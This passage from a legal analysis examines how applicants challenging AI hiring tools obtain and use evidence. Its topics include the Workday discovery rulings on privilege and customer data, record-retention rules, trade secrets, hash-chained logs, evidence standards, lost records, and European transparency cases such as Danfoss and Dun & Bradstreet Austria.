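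Judge Beeler refused to order Workday to produce the bias tests because they were covered by attorney-client privilege, which keeps a client's confidential dealings with its lawyers out of evidence. The plaintiffs argued that the privilege protects communications, not facts, and that data scientists had written the code. She accepted that facts are not privileged, a rule from *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). But to give legal advice, Workday's lawyers had chosen which data to test, and she reasoned that those choices could reveal the lawyers' thinking. Workday had also let only the people who needed the results for that advice see them, and had not sent them to any regulator.

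The plaintiffs then argued that Workday had given up the privilege by advertising its bias testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet." The judge disagreed, because Workday had not relied on the tests in the lawsuit. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter for defense lawyers, warns that a company that defends itself with favorable tests risks having to produce the data.

A technical file does not become privileged just because lawyers were present. Favro, in *AI Governance*, contrasts the ruling with a copyright case against OpenAI, in which a court treated a spreadsheet of prompts and outputs as an ordinary business document because lawyers had played little or no part in making it. Routine testing for a regulator would probably not be protected either. Still, the ruling gives companies a reason to run their most candid tests through their lawyers, so that applicants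 will not see them.

The privilege did not cover raw applicant data, so an expert could in principle run new tests on it, but the plaintiffs did not get that data from Workday either. Workday hosts the data, but CDF Labor Law (2026) reports that its contracts make the customers the owners of their content. The contracts let Workday disclose the data when the law requires it, and the plaintiffs argued that a court order would meet that condition. Judge Beeler answered that "control" means a legal right to obtain documents on demand, which Workday lacked because its customers could go to court to block the disclosure.

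Workday may release the data if a court orders it to, but the court will not order it to because Workday cannot release the data at will. A year earlier, Judge Lin had thought Workday could probably use the exception for court orders, at least to work out whom to notify. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that some customers the plaintiffs subpoenaed told them to get the data from Workday. Judge Beeler encouraged the parties to work out the problem together.

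She did order Workday to produce reports on its own workforce, namely its EEO-1 filings and its documents for the Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs, which oversees federal contractors. Workday uses the same tools to hire its own staff, so the reports bear on whether it knew about disparities. They are a poor substitute for applicant data, and now that the EEOC has abolished the EEO-1, later plaintiffs may not get even these reports. On June 24 Judge Lin upheld the discovery order.

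Their lawyers' delay, as well as the rules, helps explain why the plaintiffs have so little. Workday gave them a list of customers in October 2025, but by mid-January 2026 their lawyers had not subpoenaed any outside companies. The lawyers had also left whole volumes of documents unopened for months. In the *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026), Judge Lin wrote that Workday's evidence strongly suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel."

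### Absence of evidence as a defense

The plaintiffs have since asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants. On November 10, 2026, Workday opposed the request and asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored the great majority of those people. Workday also argues that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyze age, because the data from discovery contains no ages.

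Both points may be accurate, but they describe only what the plaintiffs obtained. Employers that enabled the features may still hold the scores. In 2025, Judge Lin suggested using graduation years to estimate age.

Workday's most substantive argument is that the plaintiffs' declarations report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the software made no difference, because people join a lawsuit of this kind after employers reject them, and their declarations would consist almost entirely of rejections whatever the software did. A fair comparison needs records of everyone who applied, including those who got interviews, and only the employers have those records. The judge will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

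The stockroom applicant has one advantage over Mobley, because she is suing the company that rejected her and that company has the log. If it bought its screening from a vendor, though, she may need a subpoena to get the model. If the company tested the formula through its lawyers, she may never see the results.

### Who has to keep what

No federal employment rule requires an employer to create a decision log. The EEOC's regulation requires employers to preserve the records they do make:

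| Rule | Who must keep records | What they must keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEOC regulation under Title VII | Private employers | Applications and other hiring records they have made | One year from the record or the decision, whichever is later; once someone files a charge, until the case ends |
| Regulation B, under the federal credit statute | Lenders | Applications and the information used to judge them | 25 months after notifying a consumer; generally 12 months for business credit |
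| California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025 | Employers and others the state law covers | Applications and automated-decision data | Four years |
| EU AI Act | Providers and users of high-risk systems | Automatic logs under their control | At least six months |

An applicant has 180 or 300 days to file a charge with the EEOC, depending on the state, so the one-year rule should preserve her application until that deadline. It is less clear that the rule also preserves the model. A company might reasonably regard a résumé as a hiring record but not an old version of its software, which it may overwrite when it updates.

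California comes closer to requiring a full record. Its definition of automated-decision data includes what goes into a system, what comes out, and any data used to develop or customize the system for a particular employer. But an employer could argue that a vendor's model weights aren't data and so fall outside the definition. The same regulations make anti-bias testing relevant to a discrimination claim or defense, including the quality of the testing, its results and what the employer did about them. An employer that wants credit for testing under that rule will have to disclose the tests, so it can't withhold them as privileged the way Workday did.

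The EU AI Act classes systems that screen job applicants as high-risk. These systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their life, and both the supplier and the employer must keep the logs. The Act specifies the contents of log entries only for certain biometric systems, so a hiring system might comply without storing each applicant's inputs and score. The employer's duty covers only logs under its control, so the Workday problem could also arise in Europe. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to December 2, 2027 for hiring systems.

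Lenders have a further duty that employers do not. When a lender turns someone down, Regulation B entitles the applicant to the specific principal reasons, and the lender cannot just say that the applicant's score was too low. A lender that used the stockroom formula would have to give the career gap as a reason.

### Trade secrets

A vendor will often object that its model is a trade secret. In federal civil cases this objection does not block discovery, because a judge can issue a protective order that limits who sees the material and how. For example, the plaintiff's expert may have to read the code on a computer with no internet connection, and the plaintiff may not see it at all. Such an order helps little unless the expert can also run the system.

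In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the school district rated teachers with a private company's statistical model, which estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test scores, and wanted to dismiss those with low scores. The company kept its method secret, even from the district, and the district did not check the results. The district conceded that teachers could not reproduce their scores from the information available to them. The teachers' expert had far more access to the code than any teacher but could not reproduce the scores either.

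The judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to find out whether they had lost their jobs because of a mistake. He wrote that if a public agency's secret algorithm cannot satisfy due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secret alone. In the settlement that followed, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

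That solution is attractive because no one has to disclose anything, but it depends on constitutional due process, which binds public employers but not the stockroom company. A judge in her case could reach a similar result less directly, such as by refusing to let the company rely on a score that it will not let her expert test.

### Getting the log into evidence

Once the applicant has the log, she must show that it is what she says it is. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only enough evidence to support that finding, and she can supply it by, for example, describing the system and showing that it produces accurate results. Since 2017, a qualified person has been able to certify electronic records in writing instead of testifying. The rule against hearsay, which restricts out-of-court statements, seldom keeps out a machine's output, because it concerns statements by people.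 A reviewer's typed reason for an override is a statement by a person, but an applicant can usually offer it against the employer as the employer's own statement.

None of this prevents a company from quietly editing its log before handing it over. A hash function makes editing easier to detect. It turns any file into a short string of characters, and even a tiny change to the file produces a completely different string. A company can chain its entries by calculating, for each entry n,

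hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

where H is the hash function and hₙ₋₁ is the previous entry's string. If someone later changes the applicant's score from 0.61 to 0.53, her entry's string no longer matches, and neither does any string after it. The company could still recalculate the whole chain, so it should also deposit the latest string with an outsider every day. Anyone can then compare the two.

A chain of hashes proves that nobody has altered the entries since the deposit, but not that the entries were correct or that the system logged everyone. If the software misread a date on the résumé, the log will still pass the hash check with the wrong date in it.

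The expert's tests have to meet a higher standard. Rule 702 requires the side offering an expert to show that, more likely than not, the testimony rests on sufficient facts and the expert reliably applied reliable methods. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), judges consider whether anyone has tested the method, what its known error rate is, whether other specialists have reviewed it, and how widely they accept it. A re-run of the stockroom formula would easily meet this standard. A re-run of a hosted language model should meet it if the expert first reproduces the logged results and measures how much they vary. Results from switching off neurons that respond to career breaks would be harder to admit, because the method is new and few people have measured how often its results are misleading.

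Rule 702 applies to witnesses, but a party might offer a machine's conclusion with no witness to explain it. Proposed Rule 707 would hold such evidence to the same standard of reliability, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. The federal judiciary's rules committee published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. Favro, writing after the Workday ruling, says the judiciary is still considering such changes. The proposal has several stages left and could not take effect before December 2027.

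Whether the rule would apply to a hiring log depends on why someone offers it. If the applicant offers her entry to prove that the company rejected her for scoring 0.53, the score's accuracy doesn't matter, because she is only proving why she was rejected. If the company offers the same entry to prove that she would have been a worse worker than the people it hired, it is relying on the score as a prediction and should have to show that the prediction is reliable.

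### When the records are gone

Suppose the applicant files a charge in February, and in March the company's provider retires the model that scored her. Nobody kept a copy.

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party loses electronic information it should have kept for a lawsuit, because it failed to take reasonable steps, and the information cannot be replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures to cure the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the loss. The judge may tell the jury to assume that the information was unfavorable, or decide the case against the party, only after finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of the information and was not merely careless.

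Even if a company can't store the model, it could take reasonable steps once it has notice of a charge. It could ask the provider to keep the old version available or, before that version disappears, run all 2,000 applications through it several times, with and without their career gaps. A judge might reasonably expect this of a company that had months of warning.

Some older employment cases were more favorable to plaintiffs. In *Hicks v. Gates Rubber Co.* (1987), the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that an employee was entitled to a presumption in her favor because her employer had destroyed records that the EEOC's regulation required it to keep. The current Rule 37(e), in effect since 2015, governs lost electronic records, so an applicant whose log was lost through carelessness probably cannot rely on *Hicks* to get the same presumption.

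Under the Uniform Guidelines, federal agencies could infer adverse impact, regardless of the employer's intent, if an employer had kept no data on the impact of its selection methods and had too few members of a group in the job compared with the local labor market. If the stockroom never recorded applicants' sex, and women were 10 percent of its staff but 40 percent of local stockroom workers, the agencies could have presumed the disparity that a plaintiff would otherwise have to prove. The EEOC has now rescinded the guidelines, which were its basis for that inference.

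A missing record can hurt the employer even if the court imposes no sanction. Under *McDonnell Douglas*, an employer loses if it gives no reason for its decision after the applicant makes a prima facie case, and a company that no longer has its formula or the applicant's log entry may have no reason it can support. In a disparate impact case, the missing record hurts the applicant first, because she has to identify the practice that caused the disparity. She could argue that the court should treat the whole process as one practice because no one can separate its elements without the records.

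### How European courts treat a system nobody can follow

European law gives claimants more help when the employer has records that nobody can understand. In the leading case, *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish manufacturer paid everyone in a grade the same basic wage and added individual supplements for things like flexibility, training and seniority. Employees knew what they earned, but not how much each factor contributed. Figures for 157 workers showed that men earned 6.85 percent more than women on average.

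The European Court of Justice reasoned that a woman in this position could never compare her supplements with a man's, and so could never prove discrimination. It held that when a pay system is totally lacking in transparency, and a woman shows that women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. A 2023 EU directive goes further by generally placing the burden of proof in pay discrimination cases on employers that ignore certain pay transparency duties. Member states had to implement it by June 2026.

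Like the Danfoss workers, the stockroom applicant has only a total, her score of 0.53, and not the parts that make it up. She could use the pass rates of 40 and 28 percent to ask a European court to apply the same reasoning, though *Danfoss* concerned pay and the court would have to extend it to hiring. She would first need to get the pass rates, which only the employer has.

In *Meister* (2012), a Russian-born software engineer in her forties applied twice to a German company for a job that matched her qualifications. The company rejected her both times without an interview and would not tell her whether it had hired someone else. The Court of Justice held that she had no right to that information, but that a national court may count a complete refusal to disclose it as one of the facts that raise a presumption of discrimination, along with her evident qualifications and the lack of an interview.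 A refusal does not automatically raise the presumption, and the German courts ultimately rejected her claim.

In December 2020 the labor tribunal in Bologna, Italy, ruled that Deliveroo's system for ranking couriers discriminated indirectly, because it lowered the ranking of couriers who missed a booked shift even if they were on strike or ill. Deliveroo had not shown in detail how the system worked, and the tribunal counted this against the company.

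Britain's Supreme Court was more reserved in *Royal Mail v Efobi* (2021). A Nigerian-born postman had applied for more than 30 technical jobs at Royal Mail, and the company did not call the people who had rejected him to testify. The court held that tribunals may draw an inference from a witness's absence if common sense supports it, but do not have to.

Europe's data protection law separately entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of how the system had used her data to reach that result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every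 step would be enough. If the company claimed a trade secret, it had to give the information to the court or the data protection authority, which would weigh the competing interests.

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. A company can find this out with a counterfactual re-run, even if nobody can interpret the model, as long as it still has the model.

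### Should a complete but unreadable log count as transparent?

If the stockroom company, now using a language model, withholds nothing and gives the applicant her résumé, the prompt, the score, the weights and the settings, she still cannot tell why she scored 0.53.

The company can argue that it has been as transparent as anyone could be. It cannot read the weights either, so it is not hiding a reason it knows. Her expert can re-run the decision, which would be impossible if a manager had made it. Treating the log as opaque might even push employers back to managers who write nothing down.

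But the rule in *Danfoss* depended on whether the worker could find out what had counted for and against her, regardless of whether the employer was hiding something. She cannot learn this from billions of weights alone, just as a complex formula would not have satisfied the court in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The fear about managers is also weaker than it seems, because the Danfoss supplements came from human judgments, and an employer that returned to unexplained human decisions would face the same rule.

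A sensible test of transparency is whether the other side can use the log to answer the legal questions in the case. If the applicant's expert can run the model with the original prompt, reproduce the logged scores, and get repeatable results after changing her name or career gap, a court can fairly treat the log as transparent on those points, even though nobody can interpret the model's weights. If the provider has retired the model, or the applicant's result varies so much between runs that comparisons are inconclusive, the log is opaque, however large it is. Some cases will fall in between, because an expert can test only the factors that somebody has thought of.

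In Europe, a court that found the log opaque could require the company to prove that it had not discriminated, once the applicant had shown the gap in pass rates. The company is the better party to bear that risk because it chose the model and could have tested it before using it. An American court cannot shift the burden of persuasion in this way, but it can insist that the company's reason at the second step be specific enough for the applicant to challenge. A company that can offer only a number from a model that no one can run again has not met that requirement.
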